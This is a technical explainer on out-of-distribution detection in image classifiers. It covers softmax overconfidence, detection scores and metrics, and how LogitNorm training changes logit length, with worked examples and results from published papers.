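# LogitNorm and virtual outlier synthesis: two ways to train classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs

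## Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. New images of the same kind and the same classes are in-distribution (ID) inputs. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), which in most research on image classifiers means they show something that belongs to none of the trained classes. Classifiers often give confident answers to such inputs. LogitNorm and virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), both from 2022, change how a classifier trains so that its confidence better indicates whether an input is familiar.

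In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on driving images from the BDD-100k dataset, then gave it a picture of a moose. The detector had no class for moose, but it assigned the animal to one of its known classes with high confidence. A detector in *Unknown Aware Object Detection* (2022) similarly labels a deer as a pedestrian, and nothing in the output distinguishes such errors from correct labels.

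### From pixels to probabilities

Suppose a much simpler network has only three classes: car, pedestrian and stop sign. Its layers turn the pixels of the moose picture into a list of numbers. The activations of the last layer before the class scores are the feature vector. The final layer then computes a weighted sum of those features for each class, which yields one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

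$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the moose logits of 2 for car, 5 for pedestrian and 1 for stop sign. The exponentials are about 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, so pedestrian gets 94% of the total. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives −3, 0 and −4, but pedestrian still gets 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The classifier can therefore be as confident about an animal that matches all three classes poorly, but pedestrian slightly less poorly, as it is about a clear photograph of a pedestrian.

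The probabilities must also add up to 100% over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". The nearest substitute is an even split, 33% each in this example, but networks seldom produce one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small difference in logits becomes a large difference in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

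Training does little to correct this. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class of a training image, and training lowers it by raising the correct logit relative to the others. Every training image has one of the known labels, so the loss does not depend on how the network treats a moose. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes this as a closed-world assumption, meaning that training proceeds as if later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training images. Cross-entropy also tends to lengthen the logit vector during training, which is the effect LogitNorm targets.

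A network's response to unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the features it learned for its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance in feature space did barely better than chance.

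A theorem explains part of the problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at its own steady rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. This holds as long as no two classes have identical slopes in that region. However, the proof needs inputs of unlimited size, and pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to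 photographs. A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar photographs therefore has to be tested.

### Detection as a score and a threshold

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts $x$ as ID when $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and otherwise flags it as OOD. Developers commonly set $\gamma$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

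Softmax confidence, also known as maximum softmax probability or MSP, is the oldest common choice of score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in the same paper that reported the 91% figure. The noise received high confidence, but real digits usually received more, so ranking inputs by confidence helped distinguish digits from noise even where the percentages were misleading.

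The energy score keeps something that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

Energy should be lower for ID inputs, so detectors use $-E(x)$ as the familiarity score. In the three-class example, the first set of logits has an energy of about −5.07 and the shifted set about −0.07, although softmax confidence is 94% for both. Softmax confidence and energy are related by $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k f_k$. For ID inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave one of those photographs a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and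 7.11.

Energy also has a weakness. *TriScore* (2026) explains that some classes tend to receive larger logits than others regardless of the image, and a raw energy score mixes this class-level offset with the signal used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly all comparisons use the same two measures. Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30.

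AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. With four inputs of each kind, there are 16 pairs. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID input scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Chance level is 50%, and perfect separation is 100%.

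FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With four ID inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. It then also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, those at 0.97 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%. The measure depends heavily on the ID inputs that look least familiar. If the ID input that scored 0.60 had scored 0.80, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while AUROC would have risen only to 81%.

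FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse. Liu and colleagues tested the classifier just described on six OOD test sets and cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% by replacing softmax confidence with energy. Average AUROC rose by about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six, a set of surface textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell by more than three points.

FPR95 figures from different papers do not always measure the same quantity. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID inputs as the "positive" class and others OOD inputs. Under the second convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging every input with a score up to 0.97. This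 includes three of the four ID inputs, so FPR95 is 75%, compared with 50% under the first convention. AUROC is the same under both. The LogitNorm paper, *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), treats ID inputs as positive, as do Liu and colleagues. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark, treats OOD inputs as positive.

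Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that neither measure reflects the width of the gap between the two groups. A detector that leaves a wide gap and one that leaves a tiny gap can both reach 100% AUROC, but the second will fail if the threshold is slightly off. They add that benchmarks often allow a different threshold for each OOD test set, while a deployed system has to use a single one. This last objection does not apply to the ID-positive FPR95, because ID data alone determine its threshold.

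Ordinary classifiers still do poorly by these measures on hard tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores computed from logits, including energy. They attribute this to a confusion between uncertainty about which label fits and uncertainty about whether any label does. A classifier may be unsure how to label an ID photograph because it contains several known objects, and may confidently label an OOD striped surface because it strongly resembles one known class. Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to a classifier trained only on known classes can fully fix this mismatch. Their argument also applies to LogitNorm and VOS, so it limits what either could achieve, but it doesn't rule out large improvements.

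### Three families of remedy

Post-hoc scores, such as the energy score, leave the trained network as it is and change only the calculation that follows it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists working without retraining as a basic requirement for a detection method, and post-hoc scores are the only family that always meets it.

Outlier exposure also trains the classifier on real images that belong to none of its classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) added a loss term that pushes the softmax output on these images towards equal probabilities for all classes. For a classifier of small photographs, average AUROC across the paper's test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. The method needs a large and varied collection of outliers, with anything that overlaps the known classes removed. It can also make a classifier too cautious.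 In a test by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images, such as corrupted ones, that still belonged to known classes.

LogitNorm and VOS belong to the third family, which changes training without using real outliers. LogitNorm removes the length of the logit vector from the loss. VOS trains against virtual outliers, artificial feature vectors that stand in for unknown inputs. Artificial outliers had a mixed record before VOS. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. In VOS, Du and colleagues create the outliers in feature space, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

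### The test images

Most experiments train on one public dataset and use others as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the usual roles when CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes, following the grouping of Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck | ID |
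| CIFAR-100 | The same number and size of photographs, in 100 other classes | Near-OOD |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, 64 × 64 pixels | Near-OOD |
| SVHN | Colour images of house-number digits | Far-OOD |
| Textures | Surface patterns, such as stripes | Far-OOD |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes, in 365 categories | Far-OOD |

Near-OOD images resemble the training data and should be hard to detect. For example, CIFAR-100 has a pickup-truck class, and it counts as an error if a CIFAR-10 detector accepts a pickup as an ordinary truck. Far-OOD images differ in both subject and low-level appearance. Researchers also often use CIFAR-100 as the ID set, with CIFAR-10 as one of the near-OOD sets.

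ImageNet is the larger-scale ID set, with about 1.2 million training images. Its 1,000 classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues could not sort unfamiliar images into near-OOD and far-OOD by content. They sorted them by how badly existing detectors performed instead, so ImageNet's near-OOD images are harder by construction. On CIFAR-100, where they did group images by content, near-OOD images are not always harder. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD ones.

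Wei and colleagues tested LogitNorm on SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN. None of these six datasets is in the near-OOD group. Zhang and colleagues left out one of the LSUN versions because its images contain visible processing artefacts that make them trivial to detect.

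## How LogitNorm changes the loss

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same number above 1 makes it more confident but no more accurate. The extra confidence still lowers cross-entropy on training images it already classifies correctly, so training keeps making the logits larger. LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length before computing the loss, so scaling up the logits no longer lowers the loss.

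### Length and direction

The length of the logit vector $f$, also called the logit norm, is $\|f\| = \sqrt{f_1^2 + \dots + f_K^2}$. Dividing $f$ by its length leaves a vector $\hat f$ of length 1, which keeps only the direction:

$$f = \|f\|\,\hat f$$

The moose in the earlier example had logits of 2 for car, 5 for pedestrian and 1 for stop sign. That vector has length $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.48$ and direction (0.37, 0.91, 0.18). Doubling the length gives logits of 4, 10 and 2. The predicted class is still pedestrian, but its probability rises from 94% to 99.7%. Halving the original length would reduce the probability to 74%. Wei and colleagues prove that, in general, scaling the logits up never changes the predicted class and never lowers its softmax probability.

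Now suppose the same logits came from a training image that really does show a pedestrian. Its cross-entropy is $-\log 0.94$, or about 0.066, and doubling the logits cuts this to 0.003, although the network has learned nothing more about pedestrians. With the direction held fixed, the loss changes with length at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \|f\|} = \sum_{k} p_k \hat f_k - \hat f_y$$

The sum is an average of the entries of $\hat f$, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If the correct class $y$ has the largest entry, the average is smaller than $\hat f_y$ and the rate is negative, so lengthening the vector always lowers the loss. The rate approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%, but no finite length minimises the loss. For a confidently misclassified image, the rate is positive and lengthening the vector raises the loss, but a network that fits its training set well makes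 few such errors on it.

Wei and colleagues recorded this growth while training a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The average logit norm kept rising for CIFAR-10 images and also rose for images of house numbers from SVHN, which the network never trained on. The same weights produce the logits for both kinds of image, so a change to the weights that increases the norm for one tends to increase it for the other.

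### The loss and its gradient

LogitNorm applies cross-entropy to the normalised logits:

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, fixes the length of the vector that enters softmax. That length is $1/\tau$ for every training image. The rest of the training procedure stays the same:

```
# training
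for images, labels in training_data:
    f = network(images)                  # raw logits
    length = norm(f) + 1e-7              # one length per image
    loss = cross_entropy(f / (tau * length), labels)
    update_weights(loss)

# detection
f = network(image)
score = max(softmax(f))                  # raw logits again
```

The tiny number added to the length prevents division by zero.

The formula predates its use for OOD detection. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) included logit normalisation with a temperature among nine losses and regularisers for ordinary classification. Wei and colleagues later applied it to OOD detection and showed how it affects confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

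The gradient shows how the new loss acts on the logits. Let $u = f/(\tau\|f\|)$ be the vector that enters softmax, and let $p$ now stand for the probabilities that come out. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $u$ is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A change in logit $j$ affects entry $i$ of $u$ in two ways, directly when $i = j$ and through the length in every case:

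$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial f_j} = \frac{1}{\tau\|f\|}\left(\delta_{ij} - \hat f_i \hat f_j\right)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule combines the two results:

$$\nabla_f L = \frac{1}{\tau\|f\|}\left(I - \hat f \hat f^{\top}\right)(p - e_y)$$

The matrix $I - \hat f \hat f^{\top}$ removes from any vector the part that lies along $\hat f$, since $\hat f^{\top}\hat f = 1$ and so $\hat f^{\top}(I - \hat f \hat f^{\top}) = \hat f^{\top} - (\hat f^{\top}\hat f)\hat f^{\top} = 0$. Because the gradient is multiplied by this matrix, it has no component along $f$. It can turn the logit vector towards the correct class, but it doesn't push it outwards or inwards.

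In the pedestrian example with $\tau = 1$, the gradient is about (0.073, −0.040, 0.054). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logits for car and stop sign and raises the one for pedestrian. The gradient has no component along $f$, because 2 × 0.073 − 5 × 0.040 + 1 × 0.054 is zero. For the same logits, ordinary cross-entropy gives a gradient of about (0.047, −0.064, 0.017), and the same sum is −0.21, so a step against that gradient both turns and lengthens $f$.

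### Scoring the raw logits

LogitNorm normalises the logits only during training. At test time, the detector computes softmax confidence from the raw logit vector, whose length varies between inputs. Normalising at test time would leave the predicted class unchanged but alter the confidence score. It would give every logit vector the same length, removing any information that length carries about how familiar the input is.

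In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this mistake on a method that closely resembles LogitNorm but normalises the feature vector instead of the logits. They trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 was 19.7% when they scored inputs without normalisation and 48.66% when they scored them with it.

The average logit norms show roughly how much the length of the logit vector matters in LogitNorm. Wei and colleagues report these norms but not the confidence levels possible at them, so the confidence figures below were calculated separately, using their averages.

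For a logit vector of fixed length $r$, softmax confidence is highest when all the other classes share one value. Call the largest logit $a$ and the remaining $k-1$ logits $b$. Confidence then depends only on the gap $a - b$, and the length requires $a^2 + (k-1)b^2 = r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widest gap that meets this condition is $r\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$. The highest possible confidence is therefore

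$$p_{\max}(r) = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)\exp\left(-r\sqrt{k/(k-1)}\right)}$$

With cross-entropy training, the average norm of the logit vector was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 for SVHN images. With ten classes, these norms allow confidence of up to 0.99999 and 0.9999, respectively. An SVHN image can therefore receive high confidence if the direction of its logit vector happens to favour one class.

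With LogitNorm, the average lengths were 1.48 and 0.49, which limit confidence to 0.35 and 0.16 respectively. An SVHN image of average length therefore gets a confidence of at most 0.16, close to the 0.10 of an even split over ten classes, even if its direction matches one of the classes perfectly.

Individual images vary around these averages. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the network trained with LogitNorm gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 0.66, which requires a logit norm of at least 2.7, and gave an OOD image 0.14. The network trained with cross-entropy gave both images 1.0.

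The pattern also appears in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Regmi and colleagues measured average logit norms of 10.25 for ID and 8.22 for OOD inputs after training with cross-entropy, and 1.98 and 0.80 after training with LogitNorm. On average, the ID logits were about 1.25 times as long as the OOD logits with cross-entropy and about 2.5 times as long with LogitNorm.

### Choosing the temperature

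Normalisation creates a new problem. Cross-entropy can approach zero because logits can grow without limit, but LogitNorm fixes the length at $1/\tau$ and so puts a floor under the loss. Wei and colleagues derive a lower bound from the fact that each entry of such a vector lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$:

$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} \ge \log\left(1 + (k-1)e^{-2/\tau}\right)$$

For ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the bound is 0.797. No logit vector reaches it, however. The correct class would need the value $1/\tau$ and the nine others $-1/\tau$, and a vector with those entries has length $\sqrt{10}/\tau$, more than three times too long. The formula for the highest possible confidence gives the true minimum if $r = 1/\tau$:

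$$L_{\min} = \log\left(1 + (k-1)\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}}\right)\right)$$

The minimum loss is about 1.42 for ten classes and $\tau = 1$, when the network gives the correct class a probability of 24%. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so even perfect training could reduce the loss by less than half. With 100 classes, the minimum is 3.62 and the loss for equal probabilities is 4.61.

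A smaller $\tau$ removes this obstacle. The table applies the formula to ten classes. Its last column shows how large the gap between the correct logit and the others must be, as a share of the widest possible gap, for the network to give the correct class a probability of 99% during training.

| $\tau$ | Length entering softmax | Lowest attainable loss | Share of widest gap needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
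| 1 | 1 | 1.42 | Unattainable |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0002 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.00000000003 | 26% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.6% |

Wei and colleagues use a temperature of 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the floor on the loss too low to hinder training. But the floor is already negligible at 0.1, so it doesn't explain why 0.04 should work better than other small values.

The last column suggests why $\tau$ should not be as small as possible either. At 0.001, a direction that favours the correct class only very slightly already gives near-total confidence. The gradient then almost vanishes, so training does little to improve the direction further. With a larger $\tau$, the direction must favour the correct class more clearly to reach the same confidence.

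Regmi and colleagues found that their feature-normalising method lost accuracy and detection performance when $\tau$ was above 1 or below 0.01. These values don't transfer directly to LogitNorm, because their method normalises before the last layer, whose weights can still rescale the logits.

Wei and colleagues searched values between 0.001 and 0.05. They compared them using images of Gaussian noise as stand-ins for OOD inputs, so the six OOD test sets did not influence the choice. However, noise looks nothing like a photograph, and the value that best rejects noise may not be the best one for OOD images that resemble the training classes.

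The search also takes a lot of computation, since $\tau$ is part of the training loss and each value requires training a new network. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope for a method that adjusts $\tau$ during training. Ding, Liu and colleagues later removed $\tau$ in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025). They divide the logits by the feature vector's average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others.

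### Why shorter logits are not enough

If long logits cause overconfidence, a simpler remedy would be to penalise length directly. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a term to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\|f\|$$

They trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.05$. The table compares this loss with the other two. The norms and the SVHN column come from the same pair of datasets, and the last column averages all six OOD test sets. All scores are softmax confidence.

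| Training loss | Average norm, ID / SVHN | Highest possible confidence at those norms | AUROC on SVHN | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 / 10.91 | 0.99999 / 0.9999 | 93.48% | 91.55% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 / 1.74 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 71.87% | 73.27% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 98.47% | 96.91% |

The penalty shortened the logits and must have reduced confidence too, but detection became much worse than with plain cross-entropy because the OOD logits shrank almost as much as the ID ones. AUROC depends only on how inputs rank against each other, so lowering confidence on all inputs together doesn't improve it. LogitNorm's ID logits are only slightly shorter than those under the penalty, but its OOD logits are less than a third as long as its ID logits.

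The result weakens the simplest explanation of LogitNorm, that long logits cause overconfidence and shortening them fixes it. Detection benefits from a difference in logit length between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The published figures cover only one penalty strength and one network, and Wei and colleagues also report that training sometimes failed to converge when $\lambda$ was too large. A better-tuned penalty might do less damage, but nothing in its formula promotes the difference in length that helps detection.

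### Why the gap appears

LogitNorm's formula doesn't obviously favour a gap in logit length between familiar and unfamiliar inputs either. Its gradient has no component along the logit vector, so the loss doesn't depend on the vector's length, and both kinds of input could in principle have ended up with equally long vectors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they explain only why cross-entropy lengthens logits, and leave a rigorous account of LogitNorm's benefit to future work.

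Researchers had seen similar gaps before LogitNorm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) describes networks whose output vectors were trained only to match the direction of a word vector for the correct label. These outputs were still shorter for misclassified and OOD images.

Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, found the same thing in classifiers trained with a cosine loss, which compares only directions. When they used the length of the feature vector to tell correct from incorrect classifications, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.84 for the cosine loss and 0.66 for ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.90 and 0.84. Their intuition is that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several labels, which pull its feature vector in different directions. If the pulls roughly cancel, the vector ends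 up near the origin.

Later work looks for the cause in the geometry of the updates. A step at right angles to a vector always makes the vector slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either side. For a gradient $g$ at right angles to $f$ and a step of size $\eta$,

$$\|f - \eta g\|^2 = \|f\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

In the pedestrian example, a step with $\eta = 1$ increases the logit vector's length from 5.477 to 5.478. LogitNorm's gradient keeps the length constant only for infinitely small steps. Over many finite steps, vectors that receive more or larger updates should lengthen more.

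In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) tested this prediction on networks that normalise the feature vector during training. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the final length of their feature vectors, then examined earlier saved versions of the network. The features of the images with the longest vectors had changed most from one epoch to the next. Networks trained without normalisation did not show this relationship.

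Haas and colleagues also explain why cross-entropy alone produces such a small gap. A known lower bound on cross-entropy is attainable only if the feature vectors of all training images have the same length, so training pushes the lengths towards equality. They suspect that networks do this by producing vectors of similar length for any input. In their networks without normalisation, the average length was nearly the same for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled CIFAR-10 images and random noise. With normalisation, the CIFAR-10 vectors became much longer than the rest. Their explanation would also fit the failure of the penalty, which leaves length in the loss, so training still controls it.

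Researchers have taken the theory further in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels, often by comparing the directions of their output vectors. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) prove that the gradient of a loss based on these comparisons is perpendicular to the output vector and inversely proportional to its length, as in LogitNorm. In their simulation with four classes of unequal size, outputs for the more frequent classes grew longer. They also trained two self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 and found that CIFAR-100 images produced shorter outputs than CIFAR-10 images. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, CIFAR-10 images produced the shorter outputs.

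These results help explain the gap, but they aren't a complete theory of LogitNorm. The equation above describes a vector that moves freely, whereas training changes weights that all images share. An update for one image can therefore shorten the logits of another. Draganov and colleagues saw average lengths fall in one of their methods even without any penalty on the weights.

The growth argument also cannot explain why LogitNorm's logits are so short, at 1.48 against 12.80 for cross-entropy. The likely reason is that Wei and colleagues used weight decay, a standard technique that continually shrinks the weights during training. Shrinking the logits raises the cross-entropy loss, so its gradient counteracts weight decay. LogitNorm's gradient does not, because shrinking the logits leaves its loss unchanged. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay gave shorter outputs in Draganov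 and colleagues' experiments.

The network isn't trained on unfamiliar inputs, so the argument needs a further step to cover them. Haas and colleagues speculate that some features are common to many training images, so training adjusts the weights behind them more often. An OOD image that contains few of these features would then produce a shorter feature vector. Regmi and colleagues similarly propose that OOD images fail to activate the features that training associates with the known classes. Both explanations concern feature vectors, but Ding and colleagues found that feature length and logit length are roughly proportional in trained networks, so the same reasoning should roughly apply to logits.

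Haas and colleagues do not establish the exact causal mechanism. Draganov and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the length of an input's output can be used to bound how much the input differs from the training data. Without a proof of such a bound, the gap is a well-replicated observation with a plausible partial explanation, and it may not appear for a new kind of OOD input.

### Constant temperatures and cosine losses

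LogitNorm divides the logits by $\tau\|f\|$, which differs from input to input, during training. Dividing logits by a number is an old technique, usually called temperature scaling, but the number is normally a constant $T$ that developers apply after training. For example, ODIN, a post-hoc score from 2018, divides all logits by 1,000 and slightly alters the input image before it computes softmax confidence.

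LogitNorm's divisor grows in proportion to the logits, so the network cannot cancel it by rescaling them. A constant divisor during training would not have the same effect. The network could cancel it by multiplying its last layer's weights and biases by the same factor, and lengthening the logits would still lower the loss.

A constant temperature is still useful after LogitNorm training because the raw confidence values are far too low to serve as probabilities. Expected calibration error measures the average difference between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found an error of 66.95% for LogitNorm and 3.20% for cross-entropy. The LogitNorm network classified almost 95% of the images correctly, so its average confidence was only about 28%.

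Scaling with a single temperature, fitted on held-out images, reduced the calibration errors to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the errors after scaling were 1.67% and 2.18%. The raw scores were therefore misleading as percentages but still useful for judging which predictions were likely to be right.

Ding and colleagues show that the normalised logits are another way to get usable probabilities. For a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 58.7% with the raw logits and 4.1% with the logits divided by $\tau\|f\|$. A developer can therefore use the raw logits for OOD detection and the normalised ones for probabilities.

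Cosine-based methods also remove length from training, but at a different point in the network. An ordinary logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. Generalized ODIN (GODIN), published in 2020, keeps only the cosine and divides it by a number that the network learns to compute from the input. At test time, it drops this divisor and uses the largest cosine as the familiarity score.

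LogitNorm normalises only the logits, not the feature and weight vectors. More importantly for detection, it restores the logits' length at test time, while a pure cosine score ignores length. Scott and colleagues' results suggest that ignoring length wastes information, because the length of the feature vector was a good indicator of whether a prediction was correct, even in networks whose loss ignored it. LogitNorm also works with standard scores such as softmax confidence and energy, whereas GODIN depends on its own score.

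Wei and colleagues compared GODIN and LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 with the same Wide ResNet. GODIN had an average FPR95 of 25.24% and an AUROC of 95.07%, while LogitNorm with softmax confidence reached 15.65% and 96.91%. LogitNorm's advantage in FPR95 was large on SVHN (8.03% against GODIN's 25.17%) and small on the scenes of Places365 (31.64% against 35.51%). The two methods differ in both training and score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the length.

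## What LogitNorm gains, and what it does to features

Wei and colleagues trained the same network with and without LogitNorm and scored both with softmax confidence, so any difference in detection had to come from training. LogitNorm cut detection errors sharply on CIFAR-10 and less consistently on CIFAR-100. The gain also depends on which score is used for detection, which Ding and colleagues attribute to reduced variation in the feature vectors.

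### The original experiments

The main network was WRN-40-2, a Wide ResNet with 40 layers. Wei and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 80 and 140. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives FPR95 in percent for each of their six OOD test sets. LSUN and iSUN contain scene photographs.

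| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 33.34 | 2.37 | 67.94 | 13.93 |
| SVHN | 50.33 | 8.03 | 79.09 | 45.98 |
| LSUN, resized | 42.52 | 10.93 | 82.21 | 68.68 |
| iSUN | 46.56 | 12.28 | 84.50 | 71.47 |
| Textures | 64.13 | 28.64 | 84.11 | 70.67 |
| Places365 | 60.23 | 31.64 | 81.09 | 80.20 |
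| Average | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.49 |

Average AUROC rose from 91.55% to 96.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.10% to 85.73% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm roughly halved the error on the hardest sets and reduced it much more on the others. On CIFAR-100, the reduction in error ranged from 54 points on cropped LSUN to less than one point on Places365, where the LogitNorm network still accepted 80% of the unfamiliar scenes. Without cropped LSUN, the average reduction on CIFAR-100 falls from 21 points to 15.

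The CIFAR-10 result held across architectures. Average FPR95 fell from 47.74% to 15.82% with a ResNet-34, and from 50.41% to 18.57% with a DenseNet, which feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

Regmi and colleagues later reran the comparison with three networks and nine OOD test sets, including some near-OOD images. LogitNorm lowered average FPR95 with softmax confidence from 51.9% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.4% to 67.6% on CIFAR-100. They therefore also found a large gain on CIFAR-10. Their gain on CIFAR-100 was little more than half the original, but they used a different mix of test sets.

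Classification accuracy barely changed in the original tests. The Wide ResNet classified 94.75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with cross-entropy and 94.69% with LogitNorm, and the CIFAR-100 figures were 75.23% and 75.12%. Later experiments found small drops in accuracy. Regmi and colleagues found that LogitNorm lowered it by 0.3 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. Ding and colleagues found a drop of 1.4 points for a ResNet-18 after 200 epochs on CIFAR-100.

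### Confidence as a ranking and as a probability

LogitNorm's raw confidence ranks inputs well, but on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it is far too low to read as a probability. On CIFAR-100, its raw calibration error was 70.45%, compared with 11.69% for cross-entropy.

Temperature scaling corrects this. At the average logit lengths in the CIFAR-10 experiment, confidence can't exceed 0.35 for CIFAR-10 images or 0.16 for SVHN images. Dividing all logits by a temperature of 0.25, for example, makes them four times as long and raises these limits to 0.98 and 0.47. The CIFAR-10 limit is then close to the network's accuracy of almost 95%, while the SVHN limit is still far below it.

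However, the calibration error of 0.41% after scaling applies only to CIFAR-10 test images. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so the correct probability for every class is zero, which no single temperature can produce. Rescaled confidence can therefore be used as a probability for ID inputs, but only as a familiarity score for other inputs.

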